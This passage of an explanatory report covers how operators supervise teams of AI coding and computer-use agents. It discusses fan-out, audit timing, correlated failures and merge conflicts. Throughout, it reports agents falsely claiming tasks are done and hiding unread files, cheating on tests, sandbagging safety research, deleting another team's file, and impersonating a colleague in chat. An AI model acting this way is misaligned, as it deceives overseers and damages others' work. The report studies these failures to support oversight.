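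Their result matters more for how an operator measures neglect time. A well-designed system asks for help at different points when the number of experts changes, so its past requests do not predict its future ones. The same is true of agents that adjust to the operator's queue. Neglect times recorded with two agents and an operator who answers quickly may be too short for a team of six, because agents that expect a long wait will try more by themselves. Some of the longer runs will rest on assumptions that the operator has not yet checked.

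## Failures that the operator cannot see

The fan-out formula assumes that the operator can see a failure or predict when one will happen. A coding agent that stops and reports "done" may need help as much as a robot blocked by a tree, but its report can look the same whether or not the work is right.

Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, changed the fan-out formula to include the extra demands that false alarms place on the operator. In their experiments with virtual and real humanoid soccer robots, predicted fan-out fell significantly in every case. A silent failure is the opposite problem, because the agent needs the operator but nothing alerts them. Researchers can measure the time a false alarm takes when it happens, but a silent failure takes none of the operator's time until someone discovers it.

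### Four ways for finished work to be wrong

- An honest error is a mistake that the agent's own checks did not reveal. In a case described by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the routine discarded every database command, because each one began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.
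- A false completion claim reports a task as done when it is not. An honest error can lead to one, but in the clearest cases the agent's own log already contradicts the report. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving. One round earlier, the benchmark's judge had reported no matching citations.
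- An agent can satisfy a check without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents doing this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. They looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix.
- Work can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. Yang and colleagues describe a database change that was meant to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but the code skipped the indexes on any table whose key already combined several columns.

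These failures call for different checks. An operator can expose a false claim or a shortcut by comparing the agent's report with the log, often without running anything. To find an honest error, someone usually has to run the software under conditions the agent did not try. A person who knows the project has to judge whether tested work is acceptable.

These definitions don't depend on the agent's intent. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, so silent failures may not always be accidents.

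### How often reports are false

Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the logs of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and three or more in 13%. The accuracy scores they give for an automated detector imply that about a fifth of all claims were false or unsupported.

The 37% includes both reports that miscount a to-do list and reports that announce a fix that does not work, so it is not the share of tasks that failed. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. That share may be lower for reports in general, since users are probably more likely to challenge a broken fix than a wrong count.

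In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents read every file they were asked to review. They gave 12 models five tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted one to four defects in each set of files. They counted a file as read if the agent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file in the set.

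| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 32% | 32% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Left files unread but claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, they hid the gap by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning the unread files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents read more files when they were required to delegate parts of the review to subagents, but they still hid the gap in at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

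Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their operators knew that the review was unfinished. Admissions also seem reliable. In *AgentSWE*, agents admitted partial completion or failure in 21 reports, and none of these conflicted with the log. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed completion. An operator with little time for checking should therefore check reports of success.

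Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to make a thorough review difficult, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent work. They also tested models older than the current ones. Their results are strong evidence that false claims are common on long, tedious tasks, but do not measure how common they are in ordinary coding.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate as 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

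Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models is uncertain, but the difference between 1% and 60% is not. An operator can therefore avoid much of this risk by choosing a different model.

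Instructions probably also affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before cheating could spread between them. Published cheating rates may also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases.

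### How often tested work is good enough to merge

For agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, passing the tests was a poor guide to whether a project would accept the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally do, so METR does not present the result as a basic limit on their ability.

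FrontierCode 2.0, a more recent benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The best model in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. METR's figure is similar, but it comes from different tasks and covers only changes that had already passed their tests, so the similarity does not mean that agents have stopped improving. On tasks like FrontierCode's, an operator should expect even the best model's work to need changes about half the time.

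### The probability that "done" is true

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks and reports every success as done. Suppose it also reports a share f of its failures as done. The probability that a "done" report is true is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks (p = 0.8) and reports 60% of its failures as done (f = 0.6). Of every 100 tasks, 80 succeed and 20 fail, and the agent reports 12 of those failures as done and 8 as failed. The operator therefore receives 92 "done" reports, of which 80 (87%) are true. If six agents each report "done" and their failures are independent, the chance that all six reports are true is 43%.

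| Tasks that succeed | "Done" is true if f = 20% | f = 60% | f = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 63% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 87% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

In the last column the agent reports every task as done, so the report adds nothing to what the operator already knew from the success rate. Admitting more failures can make "done" more reliable by about as much as avoiding them. If the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and hides 60% of its failures, the probability that "done" is true is 87%. Halving the number of failures raises it to 94%, and halving the share that the agent hides raises it to 93%.

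The results of Smyth and colleagues show that a "done" report can have a low probability of being true. If we count a review as reported done when the agent disclosed no gap, and as successful when the agent read every file, then 366 of the 988 "done" reports (37%) were true.

### What silent failures do to the measurements

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. The user noticed because the request still showed conflicts. If the user had not looked, the log would have recorded a successful run that needed no further attention.

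Silent failures make recorded neglect times too long, as in the earlier example of the misread request. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the error began 18% of the way through. Most of these runs involved answering questions rather than writing code, but the paper cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that also found early errors whose symptoms appeared much later.

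When an operator misses a failure, the recorded interaction time is too short because it excludes the time needed to repair the failure. The repair may later appear in the log as a new task, or in a colleague's log. An operator with many silent failures can therefore seem to supervise more agents and complete more tasks than one whose agents report their failures.

Repairs take the least effort when the user notices the failure straight away. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time. Half the cases needed three messages or fewer, and a tenth needed nine or more. The researchers did not time the users, but at 2.3 minutes of attention per prompt, as in the study of blind and low-vision programmers, 4.3 messages would take about 10 minutes.

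The size of the error in fan-out depends mostly on these repairs. Suppose a log covers 100 tasks, each with a 30-minute run and a 6-minute interaction, which gives a fan-out of 6. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.6, 12 of the runs failed silently. If each went wrong after 18% of its length, or 5.4 minutes, and the log is right about the other 88 runs, the average neglect time is

(88 × 30 + 12 × 5.4) / 100 = 27 minutes

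Repairs add 12/100 of the repair time to the average interaction:

| Operator time to repair each silent failure | Average interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 6 min | 5.5 |
| 10 minutes | 7.2 min | 4.8 |
| 45 minutes | 11.4 min | 3.4 |
| 2 hours | 20.4 min | 2.3 |

Correcting the neglect time alone lowers fan-out only from 6 to 5.5. If the operator finds failures late and each takes two hours to repair, the fan-out estimated from the log is 2.6 times the true value. A researcher with limited time should therefore trace later repairs back to the runs that caused them before trying to find the exact minute each run went wrong.

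### When to audit a finished task

An audit is a closer check than the operator's usual look at the result. It takes a minutes. Let e be the probability that a "done" report is false, and C the extra time that an error costs if someone finds it later instead of during the audit. Any harm to users or colleagues belongs in C too, converted into minutes. If the audit always finds the error, it saves e × C minutes on average, so it is worthwhile when

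e × C > a, or C > a/e

In the example, e is 12/92, or 13%. An 8-minute audit saves time on average if finding the error late would add at least 61 minutes of work. If an error takes 10 minutes to repair immediately but 45 minutes to repair later, C is 35 and auditing wastes time. If the later repair takes two hours, C is 110 and auditing saves time. In that case, checking all 92 "done" reports adds 7.4 minutes to the average interaction but cuts repair time from 14.4 minutes per task to 1.2, and fan-out rises from 2.3 to 2.9.

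A quicker check may find only a share d of the errors, in which case the condition becomes e × d × C > a. Skimming the agent's summary takes a minute, but d may be close to zero because the summary is what the operator is trying to verify.

Under this rule, the operator would audit either every report or none if e and C were the same for every task, but they vary. A small change to the documentation is rarely worth an 8-minute audit, but a change to the payment system might be. If a missed error there would waste ten hours, then even a 5% chance of an error gives an expected saving of 30 minutes, which is enough to justify the audit.

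How often to audit becomes a separate question when an error persists. Suppose an agent works through a queue of similar tasks and at some point misreads a standing instruction. Every later task is then wrong until someone notices. Let λ be the chance that this begins on any given task, and c the cost of each spoiled task. If the operator audits after every n tasks, an error spoils about n/2 of them before the next audit, so the average cost per task is roughly

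a/n + λ × c × n/2

The first term falls as audits become rarer and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2a / (λ × c))

With an 8-minute audit, a 2% chance per task and a cost of 20 minutes for each spoiled task, n is 6.3. Auditing every sixth task costs about 2.5 minutes per task, compared with 8.2 for auditing every task and 4.4 for auditing every twentieth. Because of the square root, the estimate of λ need not be exact. If the true error rate is four times as high, the best interval is only half as long. (The approximation works when λ × n is small, so that a second error rarely begins between audits.)

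The operator also has to audit some tasks just to learn e. The audited tasks should be a random sample, since auditing only suspicious runs would make the error rate look too high and would miss failures that raise no suspicion. The sample may need to be large. If the operator finds no errors in 30 audits, the true rate could still be about 10%, and it takes about 300 clean audits to show that the rate is below 1%.

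Software can do part of this work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, while the same model found 60% when simply asked to look for them. About a fifth of all claims were false or unsupported, compared with 3% of those the detector did not flag. The operator can therefore concentrate on the flagged claims, of which about one in eleven is a false alarm. In one false alarm, the detector flagged a claim on the grounds that nobody had confirmed that a file normally created by a successful installation existed. The detector cannot find an honest error that left no evidence in the log, so it reduces the need for audits but does not eliminate it.

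### Whether software is easier to check than a building

One reply is that software should be easier to check than a robot's surroundings. An operator can run a program many times on a copy and undo a bad change, whereas nobody can repeat a search of a collapsing building. The log also records which commands the agent ran and which files it opened.

This is true of claims about the agent's own actions. Smyth and colleagues used only the logs, without human judgment, to measure which files agents had read. This is also true when someone can write the requirement as a test before the agent starts, for example that a program must give the same results before and after a change.

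But evidence in a log helps only if someone acts on it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. In 31% of all the failed runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

Software also becomes harder to check when it depends on its surroundings. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds with a simulated client, then hung when the user started it. In another case, an agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. Checking a service that depends on real users, changing data and other companies' systems can be as hard as checking a robot in a building.

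The tests themselves may be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from pull requests can be so strict that they reject correct solutions, because programmers wrote them to validate one particular change. Tests can also be too weak, like those the agent wrote after misreading "remove inactive users". Unlike a robot blocked by a wall, a coding agent can sometimes get past a failing test by editing it.

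To include tests in the earlier formula, an operator can replace f with f × g, where g is the share of silent failures that pass the tests, assuming sound work always passes. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.6, tests that catch half of the silent failures raise the probability that "done" is true from 87% to 93%, and tests that catch 90% of them raise it to 98.5%. If the agent misread the task and wrote the tests from the same misreading, the resulting failure passes them (g = 1), so the tests don't help detect it. Tests are therefore most useful when someone else writes them and the agent can neither see nor edit them.

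## When agents fail together or damage one another's work

The previous section calculated a 43% chance that six "done" reports are all true, but this holds only if the agents fail independently. If they always failed together, the chance would be 87%, the same as for a single report.

Independence in this sense means that one agent's failure tells the operator nothing about the others. The simple fan-out formula also assumes that no agent affects another's performance. A team of coding agents can break these assumptions in three ways:

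- Common causes: several agents fail for the same reason, for example because they are copies of one model or because their provider is down.
- Interference: one agent harms another's work through files, databases or services that they share.
- Influence: an agent behaves differently because of what it has seen another agent do.

### Failures with a common cause

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The risk depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

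*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% on the other (13% by chance). Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

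Later work also suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how different a set of models is.

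These agreement rates do not show how often models fail at the same time, which is what an operator needs to know. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and only 4 of those are the same questions. That is the overlap we would expect by chance, so their failures are uncorrelated even if they give the same wrong answer on all four. The correlation between two agents' failures is

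k = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

where p is each agent's chance of failing. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this kind of correlation directly. Across 15 models, it averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Across 18 models on 63 difficult programming problems, it was 0.27. Repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

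These values come from models answering the same question, so an operator should not put them straight into an estimate. A hard question makes every model more likely to fail. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of one model on the card game Hanabi and found that shared difficulty accounts for most of the tendency to fail together. An operator's agents usually work on different tasks, so k should be lower unless something else connects them.

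Agents given the same instructions can fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program. Five coding-agent systems wrote 48 working versions in three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A few others failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

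Using different agent systems did little to prevent shared failures. Among 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake only if no more than one of the three versions makes it. If the specification is wrong, every agent that follows it will fail.

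A provider outage affects every agent that uses the provider, whatever its task. If eight agents use one provider that is down 1% of the time, all eight stop 1% of the time. If the operator splits them evenly between two such providers with independent outages, four stop about 2% of the time and all eight stop only 0.01% of the time. The average number of stopped agents is the same in both cases.

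### What correlation does to the busiest hours

Suppose N agents each do one task, and each fails with probability p. The average number of failures is Np, whether or not the failures are correlated. The variance is the sum of N individual variances, each p(1 − p), and N(N − 1) covariances, each k × p(1 − p):

variance = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)k)

If eight agents each have a 20% chance of failing in a round, an average of 1.6 fail per round. The standard deviation is 1.1 if the failures are independent and 2.0 if k, the correlation between any two agents' failures, is 0.3. The operator has the same amount of failed work on average in both cases, but correlated failures concentrate it in fewer, worse rounds.

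The severity of the worst rounds depends on why failures are correlated. The table compares two possibilities with the same p and k. In the first, some rounds have harder tasks than others, so the chance of failure varies smoothly across rounds, following a beta distribution. In the second, a single cause makes all eight agents fail in 7% of rounds, and in the remaining rounds each agent fails independently 14% of the time.

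| Outcome for eight agents | Independent | Varying difficulty, k = 0.3 | Single cause, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 17% | 44% | 28% |
| Four or more failures | 5.6% | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| All eight fail | 0.0003% | 1.1% | 7.0% |

An operator who wants enough time for every repair in 95% of rounds must allow for four failures in the first case, six in the second and eight in the third. Chen proves more generally that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 programming problems, although the average correlation was only 0.27.

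A larger team does not smooth out these peaks. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the share of agents that fail falls from 14 percentage points with 8 agents to 4 points with 100. With k at 0.3, it stays at or above 22 points for any team size. The extra rounds without failures don't make up for the rounds with many, because an operator cannot save idle time for later.

Operators can estimate k from their own records by solving the variance formula for it:

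k = (observed variance / (Np(1 − p)) − 1) / (N − 1)

If the number of failures among eight agents has a variance of 4 and p is 0.2, k is (4/1.28 − 1)/7, or about 0.3. Estimating k this way takes many rounds, since a single outage can dominate a short record.

Correlation between failures also makes an audit more informative. If each agent fails with probability p and the correlation between failures is k, the chance that a second agent has failed when the first has is p + k(1 − p). With p at 0.2 and k at 0.3, this is 44%. If the first agent succeeded, the chance falls to 14%. An operator who discovers a silent failure should therefore first check the agents that had the same instructions or model.

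### One diagnosis can repair many agents

Counting failures overstates the operator's work when the failures share a cause. Suppose an operator needs 20 minutes to diagnose a failure and 3 minutes to correct each affected agent. Eight unrelated failures, each affecting one agent, take 8 × (20 + 3) = 184 minutes. If all eight come from one wrong line in the project instructions, the operator diagnoses the problem only once, and the total is 20 + 8 × 3 = 44 minutes.

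With these times, the operator spends an average of 37 minutes per round on repairs when failures are independent and 27 minutes when they share a single cause. Correlated failures can therefore reduce an operator's total work, even though they leave more agents idle in the rounds when they occur.

This saving requires the operator to recognize that the failures are related. One wrong instruction may cause a crash in one task and a subtle error in another, and an operator who treats them as separate problems will diagnose the same fault twice. The saving also shrinks if each agent's work takes a long time to redo. And if the agents failed because the model cannot do this kind of task, diagnosing the failure does not fix it.

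The operator must also be able to change every affected agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organization can change its own agents but not the agents belonging to others that they interact with.

### How agents damage one another's work

Programmers normally give each coding agent its own copy of the code and later combine the changes with Git, a version-control system. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish three kinds of conflict between two changes:

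- In a textual conflict, both changes edit the same lines, or one edits a file that the other deletes. Git cannot combine them and reports the problem.
- In a build conflict, Git combines the changes but the program no longer compiles, for example because one agent added a required input to a function that the other agent's code calls.
- In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but behaves wrongly.

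Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of a semantic conflict. One agent caches recent prices to speed up lookups and makes the existing update function clear the old price from the cache. Another agent adds a bulk update function that writes straight to the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But when a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the next lookup still returns the cached 100.

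Textual conflicts are common. Xu and colleagues studied 2,807 code repositories with pull requests from agents, and in 40% of them at least two of these requests were open at the same time. They tried to merge one such pair from each of 716 repositories. The two changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding agent and in 41.7% of pairs from different ones. Many of these conflicts went beyond overlapping edits. In 27% of the conflicts, one change deleted a file that the other had modified, and in 15% both created the same file with different contents.

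N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, which is 6 pairs for four agents and 28 for eight. If one pair in five conflicts, four agents produce about one conflict per round of tasks and eight produce between five and six. An operator can lower this rate by giving agents tasks in different parts of the code.

The number of conflicting pairs can overstate the work of merging, though. If eight agents all rewrite one file, all 28 pairs conflict, but the operator merges the changes one at a time. The first goes in cleanly, so only seven need repair. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same N − 1 conflicts in scripted tests with 2 to 32 agents. Semantic conflicts are harder, because when the combined code fails a test, the cause could be any of the 28 pairs, or three changes in combination.

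Nobody knows how often semantic conflicts occur in everyday work. They appeared in 97% of runs on tasks that Xia and colleagues constructed to produce them, but in only one of 834 runs on pairs of real, reviewed changes to Django, a web framework. The Django rate may be lower than the rate in everyday work because developers had probably already made the reviewed changes compatible.

### Tests of agents working side by side

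*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 652 pairs of related features, giving each feature to a different agent. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the pairs, roughly half as often as one agent that did both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If every pair of agents had the same independent chance of working together successfully, we would expect 32% with three agents and 10% with four. Instead, each additional agent reduced success by about a third, so on these tasks the harm grew more slowly than the number of pairs of agents.

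A newer test shows how much of the loss comes from working at the same time. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, wrote pairs of requests that two developers might make separately. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. In "complementary" pairs, the two changes have to agree on an interface. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests at these rates:

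| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |

Each agent's change passed its own tests in 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs with parallel agents. Six combinations of other models and agent software showed the same drop. Both tests deliberately use tasks likely to conflict, so their failure rates are not estimates for ordinary work, but they are good evidence that testing each agent's change alone is not enough.

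Khatua and colleagues found that messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. The agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In the scripted tests of *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, warnings to agents working at the same time arrived after the conflicting edits, while a planner that kept clashing tasks apart avoided every conflict.

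When agents work in sequence, the second cannot start until the first has finished, but this used about the same amount of computing as working in parallel. Mediratta and colleagues report that agents working in sequence sometimes overwrote their predecessor's work. They did so twice as often when they could see the history of the predecessor's edits, apparently because they mistook those edits for failed attempts at their own task.

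Separate working copies keep one agent's half-finished edits from breaking another's tests and make a bad run easy to discard. But they postpone conflicts until the merge, when both agents may have built hours of work on incompatible assumptions. Databases and other services also remain shared unless someone separates them too.

Conflicts between agents add to interaction time, especially in larger teams. Suppose the operator merges everyone's work once per round, one in five pairs of agents conflicts, and each conflict takes the operator 5 minutes. Each task then takes an extra half minute of the operator's time for every other agent in the team. With a neglect time of 30 minutes and a basic interaction time of 6 minutes, a team of five needs 8 minutes per interaction, which gives a fan-out of 4.75. The largest team that one operator can keep up with therefore falls from six to four.

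### Competition for service limits

Agents can also stop one another without touching the same code. Providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and agents that share an account share that limit. *HiveMind* reports a case in which 11 Claude Code agents started at once on one account, and 3 of them failed because of dropped connections or server errors. According to the paper, starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

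In simulations, no agents failed in groups of five, but 73% to 100% failed in groups of ten or more. A scheduler that spaced out requests and retried failed ones reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 18%. Without automatic retries, 7 of 11 agents still failed.

The simulated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, so these rates are too high for agents that retry by themselves. But independent retries can also cause problems, because ten agents that hit the limit together may all retry at the same moment. The same could happen when a provider recovers from an outage. An operator who sees several agents stop together should check the shared account before reading each agent's log.

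### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up each other's bad habits. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid assigned programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass by breaking these rules.

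When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code that labeled each piece accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it contained a cheat labeled accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed greatly. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

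Suppose eight agents work one after another and each sees what its predecessors did. If each cheats 4% of the time regardless of what the others did, the chance of at least one cheat is 28%, and the average is 0.3 cheats per team. If the rate jumps to 94% after the first accepted cheat, the chance of at least one is still 28%, but the average rises to 1.3. Checking the first pieces of work before other agents see them is therefore much more useful than checking the last.

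Rejecting a cheat does not reliably stop other agents from cheating if they can still see it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference almost disappeared (39% and 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which is a good reason to start a new session for each task.

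Warnings worked best before the record labeled the cheat as accepted. When the record contained one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors, the share that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test. The results are strong evidence that agents can influence each other, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary projects.

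### Whether coordination demand fits software agents

Lewis and other robot researchers extended the neglect-tolerance model to robots that have to work together. While one robot runs unattended, the operator may have to spend time on a second robot to keep its actions in step with the first. They call this occupied time (OT) and define the first robot's coordination demand as the share of its neglect time that this takes up:

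CD = OT / NT

If a robot can run alone for 30 minutes and the operator must spend 6 of those minutes positioning its partner, the coordination demand is 0.2. Independent robots have a coordination demand of zero, however much attention each one needs for its own work.

The measure fits some work with software agents. If one agent changes an interface while another is using it, the time the operator spends telling the second agent about the change counts as occupied time. But unlike robots lifting an object together, agents with separate copies of the code can put off coordinating until both have finished. Most of the operator's coordination then happens during the merge, after the neglect time has ended, so the original formula would leave it out.

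A version for software agents could divide total coordination time, including merging, by neglect time. In the example with 5-minute conflicts, this gives 1.5/30 = 0.05 for a team of four and 3.5/30 = 0.12 for a team of eight. A low value is a good sign only if the combined code also passes its tests, because an operator who never looks for conflicts spends no time on them.

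## Agents that operate a browser or desktop

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. People use them to book flights, file expense claims or update customer records. Coding agents can work in separate copies of a project, and the operator can use Git to see what each one changed, but computer-use agents usually have neither safeguard. An operator who neglects a computer-use agent may return to find that it has made a payment or sent a message that nobody can take back.

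### Changes that outlast the run

Wang and colleagues, in their study of failed runs, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and restarting the agent from an earlier state would have reversed neither. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. Restoring it can also add to the damage, because a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

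These runs are also harder to review. A programmer can read the lines of code that changed, but many websites and desktop programs don't list changes, so the operator has to go through the agent's steps or screenshots. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. Reading those at two seconds each takes more than ten minutes. A screen recording may miss some actions, because in about a third of tasks GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading an application's internal data through the browser.

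Web pages can change while an agent is working, whereas files in its own copy of the code stay as the agent left them. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up moves across a booking page, so the close button is no longer where the agent's screenshot showed it by the time the agent clicks. In another, chat messages change the budget and the approved vendors while the agent is preparing a purchase order, and agents keep following the old rules. An agent can therefore go wrong just because its information has become outdated.

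Agents that share accounts can also interfere with each other. Separate virtual machines give each agent its own screen and mouse pointer, but not its own bank account or inbox. If two agents shop with one account, one may empty the cart that the other is about to pay for. The operator can't copy a live account and merge the two versions later.

### Success rates and horizons in 2026

Agents usually succeed at short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reports success rates of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best system. A typical task in the benchmark takes a person about two minutes.

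The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Each has 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard includes these results:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% |
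| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Both Opus 5 results are for maximum effort. Steel.dev, which collects scores from several sources, warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, which may explain the gap. Newer models have scores on a related benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 passes 46.9%. But only about a third of that benchmark's public tasks use graphical software as their main tool.

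In its better result, Opus 5 earned about 60% of the points on the tasks it did not complete. An operator will often take over a job that is more than half done and have to find out which parts are finished.

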